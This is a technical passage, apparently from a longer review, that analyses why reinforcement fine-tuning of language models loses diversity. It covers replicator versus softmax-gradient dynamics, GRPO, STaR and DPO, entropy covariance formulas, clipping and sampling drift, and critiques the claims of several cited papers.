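Replicator dynamics and the softmax gradient both follow the steepest increase in the same average reward, and differ only in how step size is measured. For the softmax gradient, it is measured as distance between logits. For the replicator equation, it is measured with the *Shahshahani metric*, in which a given change in probability counts as larger if the outcome is rare. A third option is to use Euclidean distance between probabilities, with a projection to keep the policy inside the simplex.

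The comparison of the three below is an original calculation that uses exact gradients in the limit of small steps. All three runs start from the same policy in the four-outcome example.

| Update rule | What stays constant for A and B | Final policy (A, B, C, D) | Reaches the edge AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | the ratio, 3 | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | only in the limit |
| Euclidean projected gradient | the difference, 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) | at t = 7 |
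| Softmax gradient | exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | only in the limit |

Under replicator dynamics, A and B keep the same log-ratio because they have the same reward. They share the probability taken from C and D in their starting ratio of 3 to 1.

**Euclidean projected gradient.** This rule changes each surviving outcome's probability at a rate equal to that outcome's reward minus the unweighted mean reward of all surviving outcomes. The mean is 0.725 at first, so A and B each gain 0.275 per unit of time, C gains 0.175, and D loses 0.725. D reaches zero at about t = 0.28 and stays there. The mean of the other three is 0.967, so A and B then gain 0.033 each per unit of time while C loses 0.067, reaching zero at t = 7. A and B gain equal amounts throughout, so the difference between them stays at 0.2 and they end at 0.6 and 0.4. The rate of change doesn't shrink as an outcome becomes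 rare, so the rule reaches the face in finite time.

Under the softmax gradient, A and B have the same advantage a, so their logits change at the rates p_A·a and p_B·a. Each probability is exp(z) divided by the same normalising sum, so multiplying each rate by exp(−z) gives the same number for both, and exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) stays constant. If we set the starting logits to the logarithms of the starting probabilities, exp(−z_A) is 3.33 and exp(−z_B) is 10, a difference of 6.67. Since exp(−z_A) is always positive, exp(−z_B) stays above 6.67, and B's weight before normalisation, exp(z_B), stays below 0.15.

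A's logit has no such ceiling. The four rates pᵢaᵢ add up to zero, so the sum of the four logits stays constant. The logits of C and D fall without limit in the long run, and B's can rise only a little, so A's must grow without limit to balance them. B's share then tends to zero, even though its logit ends higher than it began.

| Softmax gradient at time t | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
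| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |

B eventually outlasts C and D, but its probability has already fallen to 6% by t = 50. At t = 1,000, only about one in twenty batches of eight would contain B. A run ten times as long reduces its probability by a further factor of about 4.8.

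If A and B had started exactly equal, the conserved difference would be zero and they would have stayed equal. A very small lead grows very slowly. If A starts at 0.201 and B at 0.199, with C and D unchanged, A is only about twice as likely as B at t = 10,000. The tie always breaks in favour of the outcome that starts out more common, but a training run may stop long before the difference is visible.

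All three final policies are equally good by average reward, but only the softmax gradient loses B.

### How far Theorem 3.1 reaches

Sinha and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any system that maximises average reward will inevitably collapse onto a small set of outcomes. The theorem is correct, but several statements based on it are incorrect.

According to their abstract, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities "evolves linearly in their reward difference", so the probabilities diverge exponentially. This is the replicator's law. Under it, two outcomes with equal rewards keep the same ratio forever, so it could not explain the collapse among equally good solutions that the paper is meant to explain. Theorem 3.1 does allow such a collapse, but the divergence under it is not exponential. Their explanation of the feedback loop assumes that the leader's signal pᵢaᵢ keeps growing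 as pᵢ grows. But when the leader is a best outcome, its advantage shrinks towards zero as the average reward approaches its own, and the signal shrinks too. In the example, the odds of A against B are about 155 to 1 at t = 1,000 and 750 to 1 at t = 10,000. The lower bound of Mei and colleagues also counts against exponential divergence, because if every worse outcome vanished exponentially, the shortfall in average reward would too.

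Sinha and colleagues also describe a point of no return, after which the outcome with the largest signal moves irreversibly towards probability 1. This claim fails when the early leader is not one of the best outcomes. Take A, C and D with their usual rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. C's signal is 0.036 and A's is 0.007. C rises to about 96%, and A falls to about 3%. But as D disappears, the average reward rises above 0.9, C's advantage turns negative, and A overtakes C near t = 370. Mei and colleagues proved that the exact softmax gradient converges to an optimal policy from any starting logits, so A's probability must eventually approach 1. A's temporary decline is still a hazard if training stops early or if A becomes too rare to sample.

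The paper extends the argument to equal rewards, claiming that the more likely outcome still receives the larger update. But if *all* outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. The relative probabilities of tied outcomes change only when some other outcome has a different reward. If the tied outcomes are above the average reward, the more common one gains probability relative to the other, whereas if they are below it, the more common one is pushed down faster and the two become more equally likely.

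The remaining claim, made in the abstract, is that collapse is independent of exploration strategy, entropy regularisation and optimisation algorithm. The text under the theorem repeats most of this but adds the condition "as long as the objective remains expected return". An entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the objective, so the condition excludes the regularised cases that the same sentence lists. The optimum found earlier for average reward plus an entropy bonus keeps A and B equally likely, and the softmax gradient of that objective does not drive the probability of either to zero. Collapse also depends on the algorithm, since the replicator and the projected gradient both maximise plain average reward and keep B.

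Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each outcome and follows the exact, unregularised softmax gradient. If several outcomes tie for the highest reward, only the one that was most common at the start keeps any probability in the limit, unless others started exactly level with it. The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency, which cancels the factor pᵢ that causes this.

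### Scores that depend on the policy

Real training methods rarely use the raw reward as the score. They filter samples, compare them with one another or learn from pairs, so an outcome's effective score can depend on its current probability under the policy. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar put three such methods into replicator form, with a score φᵢ in place of the reward. Without noise and with a negligible entropy bonus, the log-ratio of the probabilities of responses i and j changes at the rate φᵢ − φⱼ. All three methods suppress wrong answers, but they affect the variety of correct answers differently.

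For STaR, which retrains on the model's own successes, a correct response's score is its share of the total probability of correct responses, and a wrong response scores zero. A more common correct response therefore scores higher, becomes more common still, and eventually takes all the probability. Suppose A and B are the correct answers in the example and C and D are wrong. A's share is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, so the log of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.5 at first and nearly 1 later. Unlike the softmax gradient on a fixed reward, this process speeds up, and the collapse is exponential.

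GRPO scores each sample by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If s of the G samples are correct, each correct one scores √((G − s)/s). This depends on how many samples are correct but not on which ones, so all correct responses have the same expected score and the ratios between their probabilities stay fixed. The log-odds of any correct response against any wrong one grow throughout training, at a rate between 0.875 and 2.65 for groups of eight.

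In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model of preference training with DPO, the score of a preferred response falls as its probability rises. Rarer preferred responses therefore catch up, and A and B would end up equally likely. They don't regard this as a success, because it equalises the probabilities of rewordings of the same idea as readily as those of different ideas, and it shifts probability towards longer responses.

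These results make up the noise-free part of the *Diversity Decay Theorem*, which its scope note limits to STaR, GRPO and DPO. The name is a little misleading for this part, because diversity among correct answers decays only under STaR, while it stays constant under GRPO and increases under DPO. The decay that the theorem predicts for GRPO depends on random drift from finite batches.

The STaR result also depends heavily on the chosen score. If each round instead collects a very large number of samples, keeps the correct ones and refits the model to them exactly, the new policy is the old one restricted to correct answers. A and B keep their ratio of 3 to 1, and every wrong answer disappears in one round. The ratio of A to B grows only if the refit is incomplete or the score is like the one above.

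### Why the two papers disagree about GRPO

Both papers analyse GRPO without noise, using the same reward and advantage. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that the ratios between correct answers stay fixed, while Theorem 3.1 implies that the most common correct answer comes to dominate. The results differ because of the factor pᵢ, which appears when gradient ascent acts on a table of logits but not in the replicator form. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't explain the difference, because with right-or-wrong rewards it changes only how fast the policy moves along the same path.

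The size of the disagreement is easiest to see at equal accuracy, because the runs' time scales are not comparable. In the next table, also an original calculation, A and B are again correct, C and D are wrong, and each run stops when 99% of the probability is on correct answers.

| Model of training | Odds of A against B at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting policy (40% accuracy) | 3 to 1 |
| GRPO in replicator form | 3 to 1 |
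| GRPO as softmax gradient on a table of logits | about 58 to 1 |
| STaR score in replicator form | about 400 to 1 |
| STaR as softmax gradient on a table of logits | about 58 to 1 |

The two softmax rows are identical because one small gradient step towards the filtered samples changes the logits in the same proportions as a GRPO step. STaR and GRPO therefore follow the same path at different speeds, and the contrast between them in the Diversity Decay Theorem disappears in this setting.

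Sinha and colleagues' law is correct for a policy that is a table of logits trained by plain gradient ascent. GRPO samples in proportion to pᵢ when it estimates its gradient, and nothing in the plain method cancels that factor. The replicator form requires a different update, such as Hennes and colleagues' modified policy gradient, which skips the differentiation through the softmax.

Experiments can't easily settle the question, because drift produces similar results. In Sinha and colleagues' grid with two equally rewarded end points, GRPO found both early in training but finished with nearly 100% of its samples at the one with more paths leading to it. This fits the softmax law if some paths end elsewhere with a lower reward, because both end points are then above average for a while. If every path led to one of the two, all advantages would be zero and the exact reward gradient would not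 move the policy towards either, so the loss of the other end point would have to come from something else, such as the randomness of finite groups. Language models are further from either idealisation, since an update to one response also changes the probabilities of others.

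## When entropy falls and when it first rises

A policy that puts most of its probability on a bad outcome has to spread that probability out before it can concentrate it on a good one. Entropy can therefore rise for much of a training run, even as average reward climbs and worse outcomes lose probability.

### The covariance formula

Differentiating H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ gives

dH/dt = −Σ (dpᵢ/dt)(log pᵢ + 1).

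The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting the replicator equation, dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), leaves

dH/dt = −Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) log pᵢ = −Cov(r, log p),

where the covariance weights each outcome by its current probability. Under gradient ascent on a table of logits, each logit moves at the rate pᵢaᵢ instead of aᵢ, so probability times advantage takes the place of reward:

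dH/dt = −Cov(p·a, log p).

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, state both results as first-order approximations for small steps. They call the replicator case natural policy gradient.

Entropy falls when the more likely outcomes tend to be the better ones, and rises when the better outcomes are mostly rare. In the four-outcome example, the starting covariance is 0.051 for the replicator equation and 0.017 for the softmax gradient, so entropy falls from the start under both.

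A neural network has no separate logit for each outcome, and raising one token's probability also changes others. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a formula that includes the simple covariance as a special case. It has an extra factor for each pair of tokens, which measures how far their gradients point in the same direction.

### A good outcome that starts out rare

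Suppose there are only two outcomes, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the good one starts with probability 0.01. If p is its current probability, the replicator formula becomes

dH/dt = −p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)),

which is positive until p reaches one half.

| Time t | Probability of the good outcome | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
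| 9.2 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 14 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |

The average reward rises throughout, while entropy climbs to its maximum and then falls towards zero. The softmax gradient takes the policy through the same probabilities, but entropy peaks at about t = 54. Entropy is 0.056 whether the policy is right 1% or 99% of the time.

With fixed rewards, the replicator equation does guarantee a fall in entropy late in training. Its covariance can also be written as

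Cov(r, log p) = Σ pᵢ(r* − rᵢ)(−log pᵢ − H).

The best outcomes contribute nothing to this sum, and a worse outcome contributes a positive amount whenever its probability is below exp(−H). The probabilities of all worse outcomes tend to zero, while exp(−H) is always at least 1/n for n outcomes. From some point on, every worse outcome therefore has probability below exp(−H), and entropy can only fall.

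A run can still end with more entropy than it started with, as in the earlier case that began with probability 0.95 on D. Under the replicator equation, its entropy rises from 0.25 to about 1.32 nats near t = 4, then falls only to 0.69.

The final entropy depends on which face the policy approaches and where on that face it ends. Of the three update rules compared earlier, the replicator equation ends at (0.75, 0.25) on the edge AB, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. The Euclidean projected gradient ends with 0.67 nats, and the softmax gradient ends at a vertex, with zero entropy. All three reach the same average reward, so the softmax gradient's additional loss of entropy does not increase the reward.

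### Rewarded and punished samples

Training algorithms raise or lower the probability of individual samples, and either change can raise or lower entropy. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a token increases entropy if its probability is below exp(−H) and decreases entropy if it is above. This threshold is the probability each outcome would have in an even distribution with the same entropy, and it is 0.28 at the start of the four-outcome example. Raising B's logit therefore spreads the policy out, while raising A's or C's sharpens it. Lowering D's logit also sharpens the policy, because D's probability of 0.2 is below the threshold.

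*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a similar result for a sampled policy-gradient update. The entropy change is the sample's advantage multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the token and the model's current probabilities. Reversing the sign of the advantage therefore reverses the effect on entropy.

Two studies of language models identify rewarded tokens as the main cause of entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) bases this on analysis and experiments. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) argues that rewarding a sampled token sharpens the distribution and punishing one flattens it.

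The claim about punishment is not true in general. In the four-outcome example, D is the only outcome with a negative advantage, yet samples of D account for about 94% of the initial rate of entropy loss under the softmax gradient. Punishment flattens the distribution when the punished outcome is common. *e3* (2025) proves that if the most likely action is wrong, a small enough step against a sampled error raises entropy with a probability at least as high as that of sampling the most likely action. The experimental finding about rewarded tokens may therefore depend on whether a model's mistakes tend to be common or rare.

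### Entropy and reward in reasoning models

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. They used no KL penalty by default and measured the average next-token entropy on training prompts. In every run without entropy control, entropy dropped sharply and then fell slowly towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

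"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" tests its covariance formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance was large while entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive. It was higher for easy prompts, where the model's more probable answers were more often right. The abstract's claim that the covariance and the entropy differences "matched exactly" is too strong, because the experiment shows two curves with similar shapes and divides log-probabilities by response length, which the theorem does not do.

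*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) provides a stronger numerical test. A covariance approximation correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between successive checkpoints, taken from 11 training runs. It explained about 94% of the variance in the size of the changes, with a median error of 13%. The test left out failed runs, so it doesn't show how well the approximation works when training breaks down.

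Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple curve to accuracy R and entropy H:

R = b − a exp(H).

For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The coefficients a and b were much the same for three training algorithms and changed smoothly with model size. Setting the entropy H to zero gives a predicted accuracy of b − a, which the researchers interpret as a ceiling on performance. In their account, the model gains reward by losing entropy until none is left.

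The curve has some theoretical support. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives approximately the same formula, but assumes that the target model has an average reward of 1 and that the learning rate shrinks on a particular exponential schedule.

The formula can't hold for every training run. In the two-outcome example, each entropy below the maximum occurs at two levels of accuracy, so no single curve of R against H can describe both. The fit probably works because capable base models start on the side where entropy falls, with likely answers that are already better than average. Cui and colleagues caution that the formula may not be universal, since studies with other models or off-policy data found different patterns of entropy.

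Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy gains require a loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off.

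Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for instruction following. On the five maths benchmarks, it was between −0.15 and 0.42. Low entropy therefore does not reliably indicate high accuracy, even for models trained on maths.

The fitted ceiling, b − a, is better understood as a forecast for training without entropy control, since Cui and colleagues' own interventions also show that it is not a limit on what a model can learn. One of them, KL-Cov, penalises changes only to the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 2 in every 1,000. It kept entropy at more than ten times the level where the baseline flattened out. Average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks was 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6% with the baseline for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2% and 45.8% for the 32-billion one.

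### Clipping and other ways to hold entropy up

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of samples. To limit how far the policy drifts, they stop reinforcing a rewarded token once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and stop suppressing a punished token once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can't reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08.

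DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 so that rare successful tokens can gain more probability. When Jin and colleagues made this change, known as Clip-Higher, entropy rose instead of collapsing. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 caused the worst collapse of the settings they tried, because it let rare unsuccessful tokens lose more probability. Raising it to 0.88 kept entropy higher than the default did. With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the default limits and rose faster under Clip-Higher.

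Clipping affects entropy even when the reward carries no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this for a small Qwen2.5 model trained on random rewards. In the title, "clip-high" means that the upper limit blocks an update, which happens less often with Clip-Higher. A random reward has no expected covariance with log-probability, so the exact reward gradient would not change entropy. The systematic change must come from how the algorithm handles its samples.

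Number format can also reduce entropy. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16 makes the ratio of new to old probability look too large on average. Rare successful tokens then hit the upper limit too early and unsuccessful ones hit the lower limit too late, and both errors reduce entropy. After they fixed the numerical problems, their models solved 79% of the normal test tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark for software agents, without further entropy control. They describe this result as a new record.

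Two explicit controls, REPO and ADAPO, aim to keep entropy near a target. REPO adjusts the advantages, and ADAPO adjusts the clipping limits during training. Both led to higher final accuracy than the baselines. The timing of the entropy loss mattered more than the final entropy. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, but if two runs had similar entropy until the last few steps, a difference at the end had little effect on accuracy.

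This agrees with the two-outcome example, in which a rare good outcome must become common before a loss of entropy is harmless. Chen, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, schedule entropy to rise and then fall, or to oscillate as it declines, and report better results on several benchmarks.

High entropy does not guarantee better performance. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a plain entropy bonus at one setting held entropy steady but did not beat the other runs, and a KL penalty held it steady but reduced accuracy. They found no relationship between the entropy level their interventions produced and the model's performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical reinforcement learning lessons, describes runs in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy was a sign of useful sharpening.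 Most of the reported gains come from researchers testing their own methods, so unsuccessful attempts are probably underreported.

### Token entropy and variety of method

Nearly all these experiments measure entropy per token. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies of its token choices, each averaged over the texts that may precede it. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is the entropy of an even choice among about 22,000 responses. A model with a token entropy near zero can therefore be far from a vertex of the simplex of responses.

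Most of that entropy may be in the wording. Suppose one model always solves a problem by the same method in 100 tokens, but at 50 of them it picks between two synonyms with equal probability. Its response entropy is 34.7 nats, or about 0.35 per token. A second model picks between two methods with equal probability at its first token, then always writes the same 99 tokens for that method. Its response entropy is 0.69 nats, or 0.007 per token. If training turned the first model into the second, token entropy would fall by a factor of 50 while the number of methods doubled.

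Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a measure that can detect this difference, the average similarity between two responses drawn at random. The researcher chooses how to define similarity. If it is 1 for responses that use the same method and 0 for responses that use different methods, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.5. A lower score means more variety.

Token entropy and variety often move together. Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between entropy and the diversity of responses during training. Jang and colleagues studied where the remaining entropy was. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and applied a KL penalty to 5% of tokens, varying only how they chose the 5%. Their method, SCOPE, selects rewarded tokens of intermediate probability. KL-Cov and one other rule preserved about as many high-entropy decision points as SCOPE, but their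 accuracy was lower. Jang and colleagues conclude that these two rules preserved variety that didn't help the reasoning. This evidence is indirect because accuracy doesn't measure how many methods a model uses. Lee and colleagues did count methods in the experiment described earlier, and found that a reward for varied wording did not preserve varied reasoning.

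## How finite samples and shared parameters lose outcomes

If every outcome earns the same reward, neither the replicator equation nor the exact softmax gradient changes the policy. Training can still lose outcomes, because each update uses a finite batch in which chance over-represents some of them. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so an update that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, which can favour one of two equally good answers.

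### Drift without selection

The standard model of loss by chance is the Wright-Fisher model from population genetics. Each round draws N items from the current distribution, and the frequencies among those items become the next distribution. If 12 of 16 items are A and 4 are B, each draw in the next round has a 0.75 probability of being A, but the new set may well contain 10 or 14 As instead of 12.

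Each outcome's share stays the same on average, but diversity shrinks. One measure of diversity is the chance that two random draws from the policy differ, D = 1 − Σ pᵢ². Draw twice, with replacement, from the new set of N items. With probability 1/N both draws pick the same item. Otherwise they pick two items that came independently from the old distribution, and those differ with probability D. The expected diversity after one round is therefore

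E[D′] = (1 − 1/N) D.

With 16 items, expected diversity halves about every 11 rounds. Eventually all the items have the same outcome, which geneticists call *fixation*, and the other outcomes can't return because nothing produces them.

The probability that an outcome takes over equals its starting share. A's share averages 0.75 across runs in every round, and each run ends with that share at either 1 or 0, so A must win 75% of runs and B the other 25%. Under the exact softmax gradient, the tied outcome that starts out more common wins every time. Repeating a run with different random seeds can therefore help distinguish the two causes.

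Drift thus takes a policy to a vertex even when all outcomes have the same reward. When rewards differ, drift can also eliminate the best outcome if that outcome is rare enough to disappear before its advantage has had much effect.

### Small steps instead of full resampling

A gradient step with a small learning rate replaces only a little of the old policy. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, whose noise-free model of GRPO keeps the ratios between correct answers fixed, add sampling noise with the update

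p′ = p + η(F(p) + n/B − p),

where F is the noise-free change, η the step size, B the batch size and n the list of counts in the batch. If F is zero and η is 1, this is the Wright-Fisher model. With a smaller η, the new policy is a blend of the old policy, with weight 1 − η, and the batch frequencies, with weight η. The variance of each random change then contains a factor η², so each step multiplies expected diversity by 1 − η²/B, a loss of only a fraction η²/B.

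| Step size η | Steps to halve expected diversity, B = 16 | B = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full resampling) | 11 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 0.01 | 111,000 | 444,000 |

Smaller steps also slow learning from the reward, so it is fairer to compare runs after the same total of step sizes. Drift per unit of this total is proportional to η/B. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that the noise disappears as this ratio goes to zero and that the policy then follows the noise-free path. The equation in their main text scales the noise by 1/√B and leaves out the step size, which would overstate drift for a small learning rate. Their appendix has the correct scaling.

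When an outcome is missing from a batch, full resampling sets its probability to zero permanently, while a step with η = 0.01 reduces it by 1%. If every probability stays above a positive floor, the policy can concentrate but never reach fixation, as the appendix also notes. The "eventual fixation" that the Diversity Decay Theorem predicts for GRPO therefore requires the floor to vanish.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar illustrate the drift with 12 possible responses, 8 of them correct. With batches of 16, a single response came to dominate after a median of about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, this had not happened by step 5,000. Faster drift in smaller batches fits the theory, but the update rule printed for this experiment gives every correct response the same score whatever the batch contains. That rule would keep the ratios between their probabilities constant, so the description must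 omit a source of noise.

Their noise term also acts whatever the rewards are, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if all 16 responses in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the group causes no change. At 99% accuracy, about 85% of groups are all correct. Drift among correct answers in GRPO therefore slows as the wrong answers disappear.

### Methods missing from a group

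Suppose a correct but unusual method has probability 0.02. A group of 16 samples misses it with probability 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. Ten visits to the same problem give 160 samples, which miss it only 4% of the time. But if the method's probability has meanwhile fallen to 0.002, those 160 samples miss it 73% of the time, about as often as 16 samples did before.

A method's average probability doesn't fall just because the method is likely to be absent from a sample. In the Wright-Fisher model, a method with a share of 0.02 drops to zero in 72% of rounds, but a single appearance raises its share to 0.0625, and the gains exactly balance the losses on average. Nearly all runs lose the method, but a few make it much more common, so an average over many runs can hide the loss.

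### The finite-batch condition

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines when the missing answers lose probability. In its model, all correct modes have the same non-negative advantage A₊ and all wrong ones the same negative advantage A₋. Sharpening counts as moderate if no correct mode loses probability, and as *over-sharpening* if any does. This definition of over-sharpening is very broad. For example, a policy with 60% on correct answer A, 20% on correct answer B and 20% on wrong answers over-sharpens if it moves to an even split of A and B, even though it is then always right and no longer favours A.

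With unlimited samples and an objective equal to the average advantage minus a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each outcome's reference probability by exp(A/β), where A is the outcome's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. All correct modes have the same factor, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. No wrong mode has a larger factor, and rescaling divides by the average factor, so no correct mode loses probability.

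For a group of G samples in which mode i appears Nᵢ times, Fan and colleagues replace the factor by exp(NᵢAᵢ/(βG)). A mode that does not appear has Nᵢ = 0 and a factor of 1, so its new probability is its old one divided by the average factor Z′. If Z′ is above 1, all unsampled modes shrink by the same proportion, whether they are right or wrong. For advantages normalised within the group, Fan and colleagues prove that

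Z′ ≥ 1 + (σ/β)(π⁺ − π⁻),

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, π⁺ is the reference probability of the least likely correct mode in the sample, and π⁻ is that of the most likely wrong one. Unsampled correct modes therefore lose whenever a group has mixed results and every correct mode in it was more likely beforehand than every wrong one. This tends to happen on problems that the model already handles well.

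In the four-outcome example, suppose A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and a group of eight contains four As and four Ds. A is more likely than D, so the condition holds. B's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.090 with β = 1, and to 0.002 with β = 0.1. If the wrong samples are Cs instead, the condition fails because C is more likely than A, but B still falls to 0.096 with β = 1. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for suppression, and with a small β, unsampled modes can lose probability in many cases it doesn't cover.

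These figures describe the target policy that the group's update moves towards. A single gradient step goes only a small part of the way, and the appendix expresses the resulting policy as a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the target.

The derived formula doesn't maximise the objective printed above it, which multiplies each advantage by the logarithm of a probability. With an ordinary KL penalty, that objective has no maximum if a group contains a wrong answer, because it grows without limit as the wrong answer's probability goes to zero. The formula would be correct if the objective used the probability instead of its logarithm.

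The other problem is that the finite-batch formula doesn't approach the infinite-sample one as the group grows. In a very large group, Nᵢ/G approaches the mode's probability pᵢ, so the factor becomes exp(pᵢAᵢ/β) instead of exp(Aᵢ/β). In the four-outcome example with β = 0.1, the infinite-sample formula raises B from 0.1 to 0.25, while the finite-batch formula, applied to a group with exactly the right proportions, lowers it to 0.028. The extra factor pᵢ causes this fall, since such a group has no sampling error. The same factor makes the exact softmax gradient favour the more common of two tied outcomes. Fan and colleagues therefore blame finite batches for a loss that comes partly from weighting outcomes by their frequency.

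### Experiments with cats and Qwen models

Fan and colleagues demonstrated collapse from sampling by training a small classifier with four labels, Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They showed it only Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". Over 500 steps, the classifier settled on one of the two, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, the classifier collapsed within about 20 steps.

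Raw rewards caused the fastest collapse, and subtracting the group mean slowed it somewhat, as we would expect if drift caused the collapse. With raw rewards, a group in which every label is correct still reinforces whichever label happened to be more common in it, but after subtraction such a group has no effect.

Their first remedy multiplies the advantage of each correct sample by the number of wrong samples in its group. In a group of eight, a single success has its advantage multiplied by seven, while seven successes keep theirs unchanged. This shifts training towards hard problems but treats all correct answers in a group alike, and in the classifier it only slowed the collapse. The second remedy trains another network to recognise frequently sampled outputs and makes the policy sample them less. Adding it stopped the collapse, but for language models sampling then took five times as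 much compute.

Fan and colleagues support the first remedy by arguing that a related correction makes the lower bound on Z′ equal to 1. This can't show that suppression stops, because suppression occurs when Z′ is above 1. If anything, the new bound implies that unsampled modes can never gain probability.

They then trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for 2,000 steps, with eight responses per problem. On average across six maths benchmarks, the first remedy raised pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight samples is correct, by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over the best baseline. Average accuracy rose by about one point for the 4 and 14 billion parameter models and by 0.03 points for the 8 billion parameter model. These figures compare each method's best checkpoint.

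Adding the remedy to DAPO also kept the 8-billion-parameter model's policy entropy between 0.20 and 0.24, while with DAPO alone it ended at about 0.08. The improvements are modest but fairly consistent. They don't directly test the theory, because neither pass@8 nor entropy measures how many correct methods survive.

### How one update moves other answers

Because all of a neural network's answers depend on the same parameters, rewarding one affects the others through more than normalisation. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe the resulting interactions with one number for each pair of responses. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of response i with respect to the parameters. A small step on response j with advantage Aⱼ changes the parameters by ηAⱼUⱼ, so to first order

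change in log pᵢ ≈ ηAⱼKᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ·Uⱼ.

Rewarding j makes i more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative. If K is near zero, the responses hardly affect each other.

The probabilities must still sum to 1 after the update, so the average of Kᵢⱼ over i, weighted by the current probabilities, is always zero. When one response gains probability, at least one other must lose probability, and the shared parameters influence which.

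The earlier model writes two independent symbols, and the correct answers are 00 and 11. If each symbol starts at even odds, K is 0.5 between 00 and itself, −0.5 between 00 and 11, and 0 between 00 and either wrong answer. Rewarding 00 therefore lowers the log-probability of 11 by as much as it raises that of 00, and at first leaves those of the wrong answers unchanged. The exact reward gradient is zero at this starting point because the contributions from the two correct answers cancel, so an imbalance between them in the first batch is enough to move the model towards one of them.

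Updates on one prompt also affect others. Suppose a group of solutions to one geometry problem uses coordinates and none uses symmetry. The update may make coordinates more likely on similar problems, even where symmetry works just as well. Fan and colleagues derive bounds for this effect, assuming that gradients on a related prompt resemble those on the original but are weaker, and that each answer's gradient aligns better with itself than with other answers' gradients. Under these assumptions, a method that appeared in the original group tends to gain more on the related prompt than one that didn't, and normalisation can make the missing method less likely.

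Their evidence for this part is weaker. When they trained the classifier on Persian cats, its accuracy on Siamese cats fell. But "Siamese" earned no reward on Persian pictures, so training directly made that label less likely, and the effect spread to similar pictures. The experiment shows interference between prompts, but it doesn't show that a correct alternative can be lost just because it wasn't sampled.

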